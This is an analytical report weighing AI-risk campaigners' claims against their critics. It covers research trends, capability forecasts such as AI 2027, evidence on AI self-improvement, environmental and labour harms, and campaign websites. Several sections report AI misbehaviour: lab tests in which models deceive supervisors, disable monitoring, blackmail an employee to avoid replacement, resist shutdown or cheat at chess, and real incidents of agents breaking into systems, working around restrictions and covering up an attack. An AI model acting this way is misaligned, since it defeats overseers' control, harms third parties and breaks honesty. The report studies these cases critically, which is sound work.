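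These reviews answer the charge that safety researchers neglect present-day harms, but not the same charge against campaign websites. A method that stops a medical classifier from failing on unusual scans prevents a present-day harm, whatever its inventor thinks about superintelligence. A visitor to ControlAI's home page would learn little about such work. Kasirzadeh fears that equating AI safety with preventing extinction could persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and make practical lawmakers wary of what sounds like science fiction.

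### Growth in safety research and the question of displacement

Showing that one field is displacing another requires tracking the amount of research over time. Co-authorship mostly within each field is not enough evidence. Heart specialists and cancer specialists also write papers mostly with their own colleagues, and this doesn't imply that one group is taking the other's money.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of anti-Blackness and AI safety, found that safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all papers accepted by the conferences it examined, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The sharpest rise was from 160 papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Research on racial harm grew less sharply, in step with ethics research as a whole, and stayed concentrated at three specialist conferences, which published only 63 of the safety papers. The four machine learning conferences, which published most of the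 safety research, had 30 papers focused on race among 3,307 on safety or ethics.

This supports the complaint that safety's new prominence has done little for people whom AI already harms. It is weaker evidence that safety took anything from them, because research on racial harm also grew. The percentages imply that the conferences accepted about three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so safety researchers could publish far more without displacing other researchers. The wider field was growing too. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 1,278 papers on responsible AI at leading conferences in 2024, up from 992 the year before. Some of the people now working on safety might otherwise have studied discrimination, but paper counts can't show how many.

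Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies and six American universities. They found that company researchers increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. They also found large gaps in research on health care, finance, misinformation and addictive features.

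Extinction warnings may have contributed to this, since they made alignment more prestigious. But the companies already had a commercial reason to make models obey instructions. A study showing that a product already on sale discriminates, however, could drive customers away. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers access to data on how people use these systems, so that knowledge of present-day harms depends less on what the companies choose to study.

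## Capability claims checked against the record

Judging whether campaigners exaggerate what AI can do requires comparing their claims with what AI systems have done. The claims concern what AI can do now, what it will do by a certain date, and what a superintelligent system could do in principle. The same record can also be used to judge critics' claims about AI's limits.

### Competing with people

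The pause letter of March 2023 described AI as becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and cited mostly tests and demonstrations as evidence. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to ordinary work because it tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. The best agent's work was at least as good as a human professional's on 2.5% of the projects. By this measure, AI was still far from competing with freelancers two and a half years after the letter, and Kapoor and Narayanan had been right to doubt that exam results showed how useful a model would be at work.

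Thirteen months later the best score was 41.3%, which Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) along with scores of about 21% for two slightly older models. The letter's claim was therefore premature, but AI has since come much closer to meeting it. A critic who still cites the 2.5% is describing badly outdated systems.

AI still fails at more than half of those projects. The research group Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. The group asked whether AI could automate its staff's jobs and concluded "not yet" (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

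AI has progressed faster in mathematics than almost everyone expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. These results refute Hanna and Bender's 2024 claim that language models cannot reason and resemble Magic 8 Balls, since a toy that gives stock answers cannot produce new proofs.

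### Stories of misbehaving machines

Popular accounts of AI risk often include a story about a system that lied or disobeyed. One of the best known comes from the safety document OpenAI released with GPT-4. According to the document, the model tried to hire a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and deceived the worker by posing as a blind person. The New York Times later repeated the story in an article called "How Could AI Destroy Humanity".

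*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares the retellings with the original. A researcher, not GPT-4, suggested using TaskRabbit, and the researcher also browsed the web because GPT-4 could not. The prompts and the conversation are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher also hinted that the model should lie. The story is decent evidence that GPT-4 could write a plausible lie in 2023, but poor evidence that it would have set out to deceive anyone on its own.

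A second story had even less evidence behind it. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying targets. When its human operator forbade some of the strikes, the drone killed the operator. Newspapers around the world reported this as a test result. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton explained that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment. He still thought the outcome plausible, and it may be, since a badly chosen reward can make a harmful action score well. But a thought experiment is not evidence of how real drones behave.

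The laboratory tests of misbehaviour did take place, unlike the drone simulation. In a typical test, researchers give a model a goal and then let it discover, for example from invented company emails, that someone plans to replace it or change its goal. Some models respond by deceiving their supervisors, disabling a monitoring system or blackmailing an employee. Researchers call this scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals the developers did not intend.

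Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the British government's AI Security Institute, compare these tests to the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words as people do. They had collected such moments without recording how often she produced meaningless combinations. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded everything that another chimpanzee, Nim, signed with his trainers. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace found that the trainers had been giving Nim cues without realising it, and that most of Nim's long "sentences" were repeated requests for food.

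Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in research on scheming. Much of the discussion depends on a few striking transcripts, and none of the main studies they reviewed appeared to have been formally peer reviewed. Many also lack a control condition. For example, when researchers instruct a model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and it does, the result may show only that models follow instructions. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, the researchers counted some merely unexpected moves as attempts to cheat. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of its games, but other models' bad moves might simply have been mistakes.

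Critics also object that a test's cover story often makes the result sound more sinister than it is. Suppose a model is told to answer as many questions as possible at any cost, and is then told to shut itself down. If it sometimes keeps answering, one could say that it is resisting shutdown, or that it has contradictory instructions and sometimes follows the first. A model given conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend might be just as inconsistent, but nobody would find that alarming. In the blackmail test, the researchers admitted that they had closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model.

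These are good reasons not to tell the public that AI systems "want" to survive, or to expect blackmail in offices at the rate seen in a test, but they are weaker reasons not to worry. A contrived test can still show that a model can do something harmful under some conditions, and a company that runs millions of agents will eventually put some of them in unusual conditions by accident. Summerfield and colleagues ask for better experiments because they take the danger seriously, and they don't think scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

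### Misbehaviour on real systems

When the criticism appeared in July 2025, campaigners had few examples from outside such tests, but they now have more. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Fortune reported that one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic judged the overall impact to be minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

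The websites in these cases were real, so the cases cannot be dismissed as role-play with invented emails. They do not show how common the behaviour is, because that would also require knowing how many times agents met a restriction and stopped. A model may also have sometimes mistaken a real website for part of a test, which would make its behaviour less sinister, though the police would still have received the false tip.

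Newport blames the people who ran the Hugging Face experiment. He argues that software developers use AI agents every day with few problems, whereas OpenAI removed restrictions from a large number of them and ran them in a poorly contained environment to do well on a hacking test. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental driverless cars on a motorway in the hope that one wins a navigation contest. He expects more "cyber mayhem" of this kind, but not a catastrophe.

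His prediction fits the incidents so far, but his explanation is closer to the campaigners' theory than he suggests. They have long warned that a company in a hurry would give a capable system a goal, and that the system would pursue it by means nobody wanted. There is now good evidence that AI developers can temporarily lose control of their systems, but the incidents do not support the stronger claim that developers would be unable to regain it.

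### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, is the best test of the dated forecasts because it is full of numbers and its stated goal was "predictive accuracy". It follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival. Clumsy AI agents appear in mid-2025 and get good enough to automate much of OpenBrain's coding in 2026. AI surpasses the best human programmers in early 2027, takes over AI research, and reaches superintelligence within the year. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the leading company slows down and the future goes well, and in the other, a superintelligence with the wrong goals kills everyone.

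Emily Bender called the scenario "Big Tech fan fiction", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), and Gary Marcus considered it fiction, not science. A scenario made up of dozens of specific events will almost certainly get some of them wrong, even if each was the most likely outcome at the time. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, acknowledged this in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but thought it worth making specific claims that people could check.

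The title also misled some readers. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that they had considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but that their median estimates were somewhat later. Someone can think 2027 the most likely year and still give a better than even chance to a date after 2028, because there is a limit to how soon AGI could arrive but not to how late. A campaigner who cites the scenario as a prediction that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 therefore claims more than its writers did.

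#### The timeline model

To estimate when AI would surpass human programmers, the forecasters relied partly on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR calculates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Time horizons had been doubling every several months. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters predicted.

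The most thorough outside criticism came in June 2025 from a physicist who blogs as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of titotal's main targets was an assumption that growth might be faster than exponential, with each doubling of the time horizon taking 10% less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes five months. The next takes 4.5 months, the one after that 4.05, and so on for ever. The sum of all these periods is finite:

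*5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months*

After 50 months the time horizon is infinite. The starting point also matters surprisingly little. If AI needs ten more doublings to surpass human programmers, it gets there in about 33 months. If it starts out a thousand times worse and needs 20, it takes about 44. With a steady five-month doubling time, the two cases would take 50 and 100 months. The early date therefore comes largely from the assumption that doublings speed up, whatever AI can do today.

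The forecasters had come to a similar view of the method by August 2026, when the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit Kokotajlo leads, wrote in an update that it had "huge weaknesses". People disagreed about how far growth would outpace an exponential, and different assumptions could lead to vastly different dates. It was also unclear what time horizon would count as automating a programmer's job. The forecasters added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, although the same people chose the inputs for each.

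#### What came true

The table compares some of the scenario's predictions with what happened. Most of the outcomes come from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and its August update, and the 2026 revenue figure comes from Todd.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
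| Leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion in late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
| Leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | At most about two months |
| Leading company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About seven months |
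| Chinese government brings its AI companies together in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| Leading company can protect itself from criminal hackers and disloyal staff by mid-2026 | Not yet |

The forecasters also described the agents of 2025 well, as impressive in demonstrations, unreliable in practice and still useful to programmers. But they expected chatbots in public use to stop behaving as alarmingly as some had in 2023 and 2024. They concede that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler in July 2025 may count against this prediction, which would mean they were too optimistic about safety.

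In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August it raised the estimate to 70–90%. At 75%, events that take a year in the scenario would take 16 months.

The forecasters gave themselves these grades, and their method affects the result. In February they averaged by category, which gave a lower figure than the 75% they would have got by averaging the individual predictions. But in August they dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among their clearest misses. Johannes Haus, a consultant outside the project who broke the scenario into 66 testable hypotheses, put progress at about 70% of the predicted pace until the autumn. Newsroom America reports his figure along with MIT Technology Review's conclusion that the scenario had been broadly right about capabilities and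 spending but poor on society, the economy and regulation. The AI Futures Project's own largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, at least on the survey measure it had chosen.

The scenario's dates were somewhat early, but it was more accurate than most forecasts by people who accused it of hype. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with progress since early 2025 and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. AI researchers also underestimated progress. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies, and what they promised within six months tended to arrive within six to eighteen.

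Todd founded 80,000 Hours and has argued for years that advanced AI may come soon, so he has a reason to like this result. But he openly acknowledges his own errors. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had solved 94% by September. So since early 2025, forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it, which weakens the charge that AI's capabilities are overstated.

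#### Changing dates

The forecasters have revised their dates often, and during 2025 they moved them later. By the end of that year, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, meaning AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, was late 2029. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) he moved it to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

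The largest change came in November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI that a company would choose on its own over the best human research team working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028.

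The forecasters deserve credit for changing their minds in public and in both directions, but the changes also show that no single date deserves much weight. Within about a year, Kokotajlo went from expecting automated programmers in late 2029 to expecting automated researchers, a harder milestone, in 2027. The group's model, updated in August, had given less than a 4% chance, even on Kokotajlo's assumptions, to the speed-up that the group inferred in November. This time the model had predicted progress that was too slow. A campaigner can fairly cite these forecasts as a reason to prepare for very capable AI soon, but not as knowledge of when it will arrive.

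### The critics' forecasts

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan offer an alternative view of the future, in which AI is a tool that people can control and changes society gradually. "Normal" does not mean unimportant, since they put electricity and the internet in the same class. In slides of the same title, Narayanan describes the stages a technology goes through. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, a few people start to use them, and eventually whole industries reorganise around them. The later stages take time however quickly the first one goes, so we can't judge from a high test score whether a product is useful.

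This view has been fairly accurate about the economy as a whole. Todd found no large effect on employment or economic output by October 2026, as he and most other forecasters had expected. It has been less accurate about the speed of adoption. Most forecasters on a panel that included Todd expected people to be using AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. AI companies' revenue has also exceeded nearly every forecast. The rise in the Remote Labor Index suggests that the gap between doing well in tests and doing useful work is closing, at least for work that a freelancer can deliver as a file.

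Slow adoption also does little to address the fear of losing control. A hospital may take ten years to change how it works, which limits how fast AI can transform medicine but not what an AI system can do inside the company building it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an experiment, not a product that anyone had adopted.

In the article *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025, El Louadi of the University of Tunis replies to *AI 2027* and to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He argues that the kind of catastrophe they describe requires sustained self-improvement by AI, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that cannot be fixed, and that researchers had observed none of these. He concludes that the fear of extinction mainly distracts people from surveillance and from the concentration of power in a few companies.

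Some of El Louadi's evidence was weak even then. One graph shows progress as a smooth line with no sudden acceleration, but he derived the line from the growth in computing power and a formula that links computing power to performance, not from measured performance. It therefore could not have shown AI speeding up its own development. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used actual scores and found that the best models had improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch links this to new training methods, not to self-improvement.

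Another graph shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi takes this as a sign of diminishing returns, but scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. Scores on harder tests, such as FrontierMath, were rising quickly.

Of the claims about the three conditions, the one that AI systems show no strategic awareness is now the hardest to defend, because 1,200 agents planned an attack together and tried to cover it up. The claim about lethal misalignment still holds, since no misalignment has been lethal on the scale El Louadi meant.

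### Whether AI is improving itself

Self-improvement matters most to the argument because many campaigners expect superintelligence to come from AI that designs better AI. In October 2026 Jones said of the evidence for recursive self-improvement, "There is none." The month before, Newport called the idea a "rhetorical crutch" that futurists had used since the 1960s to avoid technical details. He said that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines and that larger language models would not be nearly enough.

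Three weeks before Jones's article appeared, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimated the share of its research and development that AI was leading. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people supervised all of it. Projects led by Claude could also be less important than those led by people, so the figure does not mean that Claude produced 26% of the company's progress.

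METR staff also spent eleven weeks working inside Anthropic, ending in late October, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. This estimate led Lifland and colleagues to change their dates. They calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

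The estimate warrants caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). However, METR took no payment from Anthropic and had criticized the company's work before. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions.

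Google's safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon*, published in October 2026, instead found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the company's own work. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. Both companies could be right, since Anthropic may have automated more of its research than Google. Google also considered the whole process of developing a model, while METR considered how fast models improved on well-specified tasks. AI can make coding much faster without speeding up the whole process if researchers still have to wait for experiments to run.

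Whether Jones was right depends partly on what counts as recursive self-improvement. In the full sense of the term, AI would redesign itself without human help, and each new version would be better at designing the next. Nobody has shown this happening. The nonprofit Globaia, summarising METR's assessment, notes that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping human researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. But there is now evidence of AI helping to build better AI, although one company has found a large effect and another has looked for one and not found it. El Louadi's statement that researchers had never observed sustained, autonomous self-improvement remains correct as he worded it, though the evidence now points towards a weaker form of the self-improvement he thought irrelevant.

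Campaigners can make mistakes here too, for example by overstating METR's findings in a headline claiming that AI now builds itself. A speed-up this year may not continue, because companies may have automated the easiest research tasks first, and the rest may go slowly.

### Takeover and extinction

*AI 2027* has been accurate about revenue and programming, but that does not make the ending in which a superintelligence kills everyone equally credible. For the first two years of the story, Kokotajlo and colleagues could extend trends they had measured, but they had no such trend for that ending. It rests on an argument about what goals a superintelligence would have and whether people could stop it.

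El Louadi argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical of one. This is reasonable as a criticism of predicted dates, since I. J. Good, who proposed the idea in 1965, wrongly thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century. But the absence of an event counts against a theory only if the theory implied that it should have happened by now. MIRI claims that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, not that weaker systems would, so the years before anyone builds a superintelligence would look the same whether or not MIRI is right.

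The behaviour of present systems gives some indirect evidence. Agents sometimes take harmful steps that nobody requested, and some have tried to hide them, as the campaigners' theory predicts. But so far no AI system is known to have kept itself running for long against its developers' efforts to stop it, or to have gained control of anything a society could not do without. Researchers would need to see much more before they could estimate the chance of a takeover from incidents rather than argument.

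The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will be easier to judge. If companies still rely on human researchers at the end of that year, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong about the step their later predictions depend on. If AI has replaced those researchers, Newport will have been wrong about how many innovations were missing, and the disagreement over whether people could keep such a system under control will be urgent but no closer to being resolved.

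## Environmental and labour harms, and what campaign websites say about them

The harms that critics accuse campaigners of neglecting are already happening, which makes some of them easier to measure than the chance of an AI takeover. Electricity use is one of these, but figures on water use and on the people who label data are much patchier, and the evidence on lost jobs is mixed.

### Electricity and carbon

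The most complete figures on data centres' electricity use come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics. In April 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimated that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, up 17% in a year, and projected that they would use about 950 in 2030. On these figures, their share of the world's electricity use would rise from 1.5% to about 3% over that period.

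These totals include data centres that store photographs and run company email. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides, expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030 and that of conventional ones to rise by 40%. Combining those growth rates with the totals gives AI's approximate share:

*3 × AI + 1.4 × (485 − AI) = 950, so AI ≈ 170 terawatt-hours*

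AI-focused data centres used about a third of all data centre electricity in 2025, or roughly 0.5% of the world's electricity, and are projected to use a little over half of the data centre total in 2030. These shares only approximate AI's electricity use because conventional data centres also run some AI.

Data centres are also growing much faster than total electricity demand, which rose 3% in 2025. But they started from a small base, and Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that industry, household appliances and commercial buildings were still the main sources of growth.

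AI's electricity use can seem trivial or alarming depending on how it is measured. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use now, so someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day has little reason to feel guilty about the electricity.

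But generating video, reasoning at length and running AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than answering a simple question. As a hypothetical example, suppose a person who asks ten simple questions a day starts giving an agent one daily task that uses 500 times as much energy as a question. Their daily use rises from 10 units to 510. If efficiency then improves tenfold, it falls to 51, still about five times the original level. Total consumption can therefore grow even as each task uses less energy.

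Carbon figures can also look large or small depending on the comparison. The Usher Institute at the University of Edinburgh cites estimates that training GPT-3 in 2020 emitted 588 tons of carbon and training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 emitted 8,930 tons. The second figure is about what 500 Americans emit in a year, but only around 0.005% of the yearly emissions of all data centres. The IEA expects data centre emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, which would still be about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions.

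### Water, prices and neighbours

A world total is less informative for water, because a litre taken from a dry region matters more than one taken from a wet region. The Oxford Internet Institute estimates that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of cooling water a day, or roughly half a billion litres a year. Whether that causes a shortage depends on the local supply and the cooling system. The Usher Institute describes fieldwork in Querétaro, Mexico, on how AI data centres draw on local water and energy.

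Electricity use also has local effects that a global percentage doesn't show. Kauf found that 19 of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States were within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. In a region with spare generating capacity, a new data centre can lower everyone's bills by spreading the fixed cost of power stations and lines over more customers. Where supply is tight, it can raise bills because the region has to build more. The IEA warns that data centres are especially likely to cause problems because companies build them faster than utilities can build power stations, and often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first.

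Some data centre developers are burning gas on site rather than waiting for a grid connection. The IEA expects such plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. Spitfire News, a newsletter critical of generative AI, says that data centres bring noise and air pollution, particularly to Black communities.

AI companies control much of the information needed to check such claims. The IEA wants them to disclose their energy use more systematically, and notes that there are no comprehensive statistics on how often and how intensively people use AI. Local opposition has become a serious obstacle to data centre construction. According to a Data Center Watch count cited in Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*, opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many projects as in all of 2025.

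### Data workers and lost jobs

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2023 that the data workers who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT earned less than two dollars an hour. Transformer reported in 2026 that content moderators in Nairobi earned "a couple dollars an hour" for work that exposes them to traumatic content.

These figures describe some of the worst conditions in the industry and cannot be turned into a world average. Not all content moderators work on AI, since many remove posts from social networks. Hourly wages also don't measure psychological harm. No organisation publishes an annual total for data work, as the IEA does for data centres' electricity use, so campaigners can cite the 485 terawatt-hours that data centres used but not the number of people who spent the year looking at images of abuse. This puts anyone campaigning on data work at a disadvantage.

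Job losses are better measured, but it is hard to tell which ones AI caused. American technology jobs fell by about 150,000 from 2022 through 2025, according to Census Bureau data cited in The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026). The newspaper also reported that Meta was cutting 10% of its workers. But OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of 2022, so the early part of the decline must have had other causes, and a company that overhired may prefer to blame AI for its layoffs. In the summer of 2026, Platformer (2026) found the data "decidedly mixed" and saw no AI jobs crisis yet. Todd also found no large effect on employment by that October.

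AI can devastate a particular occupation even if it has little effect on total employment. Transformer cites a United Nations report that found occupations dominated by women are almost twice as likely as those dominated by men to have high potential for automation, though this doesn't measure actual job losses.

Workers' interests also differ. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers taking opposite sides, because members of construction unions build the data centres. The AI Now Institute argues, however, that data centres create few jobs, many of them temporary construction posts or low-paid subcontracted work. Its policy proposals for local governments call for fair labour requirements and limits on air pollution.

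### What the websites contain

A sentence about unemployment on a page about extinction mentions the problem but does not amount to a campaign on it. A campaign asks somebody to act on the problem and commits money or people to that request. Even then, the action it requests may not help the people already affected.

In December 2025, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had a long guide to AI risk on its website that covered malicious use, competition between companies and nations, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AI. The guide warned that automation could cause mass unemployment, but presented this mainly as a step towards people depending on machines and giving up control to them. It also had a passage on how surveillance and autonomous weapons could concentrate power. It did not discuss AI's use of electricity or water, or the people who label data.

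After describing each kind of risk, CAIS made proposals, including legal liability for developers and public control of general-purpose AI. None of these would provide retraining or support for people who had lost their jobs. CAIS also proposed that companies report where their training data comes from. This could help artists whose work the companies had used, but it would not necessarily reveal how much data labellers earned.

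In a list of frequently asked questions, CAIS responded to the charge that it distracts from urgent risks. It argued that society can work on current harms and catastrophic risks at the same time, as it does with different diseases, and that some current harms could lead to catastrophe. Mass surveillance, for example, could help make a totalitarian government permanent. The second argument gives CAIS a reason to address surveillance but not the low pay of data workers, which is unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

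PauseAI has given the environment much more space. As it stood in March 2026, its page *Environmental impact of AI* described the damage AI causes through mines, chip factories, data centres and waste dumps. It suggested that visitors talk to climate activists and organise "a shared protest at an AI data center".

PauseAI has also exaggerated data centres' carbon emissions, although critics usually accuse such groups of exaggerating what AI can do and ignoring its present harms. It claimed that data centres emit "billions of tons of carbon dioxide", without giving a period. The IEA's projection implies about 175 million tonnes a year now, and at that rate they would take more than eleven years to emit two billion. The IEA's figure covers only electricity, and making the hardware adds more, but probably not enough to close a gap that large. PauseAI's claim that data centres use billions of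 litres of water is more plausible, since on the Oxford figure four medium-sized ones would use about two billion a year.

PauseAI's website had roughly a hundred pages in January 2026. Only one page title was about the environment and none were about data workers, while many were about extinction, takeover or protests for a pause.

By June 2026 PauseAI was also running a campaign on jobs. In *AI is not just coming for your job*, the group promised to collect workers' stories, build coalitions with unions and parents' associations, and hold a day of action. It objected to AI systems deciding who gets a loan, a diagnosis or bail. But it still demanded a pause on developing the most dangerous systems, and it told readers that this was "not a campaign to save any one job".

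PauseAI's proposed pause would leave nearly all current AI legal, so it would not help a translator already replaced by an existing model or someone refused a loan by a bank's software. It could protect people whose work only a future model could do. It might also reduce electricity use somewhat, since companies would train fewer large models and have less reason to build data centres, but they would keep running their existing models.

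The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has spent the most on present-day concerns. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced Protect What's Human, a campaign about jobs, families and children that could cost up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. It quoted Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, said that AI was "already erasing human jobs", which may be true of some occupations but goes further than the national data supported.

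In March 2026 FLI announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to write a training curriculum for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. Counsellors can use the training whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence, so the partnership does not fit the critics' picture of campaigners who care only about the far future.

The table covers only these pages and FLI's campaign announcement, and each group may discuss a subject elsewhere on its site.

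| Subject | CAIS risk guide, December 2025 | PauseAI environment and jobs pages, March and June 2026 | FLI campaign announcement, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and water | Not mentioned | Detailed page, with a suggested protest | Not mentioned |
| Data workers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Job loss | Mentioned | Campaign, demanding a pause | Campaign, demanding AI regulation |
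| Deepfakes | Not mentioned, though disinformation is | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Children | Not mentioned | Mentioned | Campaign, demanding AI regulation |
| Concentrated power | Discussed, with proposals | Mentioned | Mentioned |

ControlAI's public case centres on a ban on superintelligence, and MIRI's on a halt to AI development. ControlAI has paid YouTube creators to carry its message. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that one such collaboration had 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000. One collaboration was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

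### Whether a group must cover everything

The usual defence of these gaps is that campaign groups specialise. Nobody expects a cancer charity to treat malaria, and a group that spreads its staff over every harm from AI may do none of the work well. PauseAI's carbon figure shows what can happen when campaigners write about subjects outside their expertise. Other organisations already work on the environment. More than 100 signed Green Screen Coalition's *Within Bounds*, a statement demanding that AI stay within the planet's ecological limits, and it would be odd to criticise them for not asking governments to prevent an AI takeover.

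Critics have a reasonable answer when a group offers a general guide. A legislator who reads CAIS's guide to learn the risks of AI will read about pandemics and rogue machines, and may conclude that water use and working conditions are not among those risks. CAIS could partly meet this objection by adding a paragraph on what its guide leaves out. A group can also rank harms by how it introduces them. On its *Artificial Intelligence* page, the Future of Life Institute writes "But there is worse to come" after naming bias, misinformation and autonomous weapons as major risks that some models already pose.

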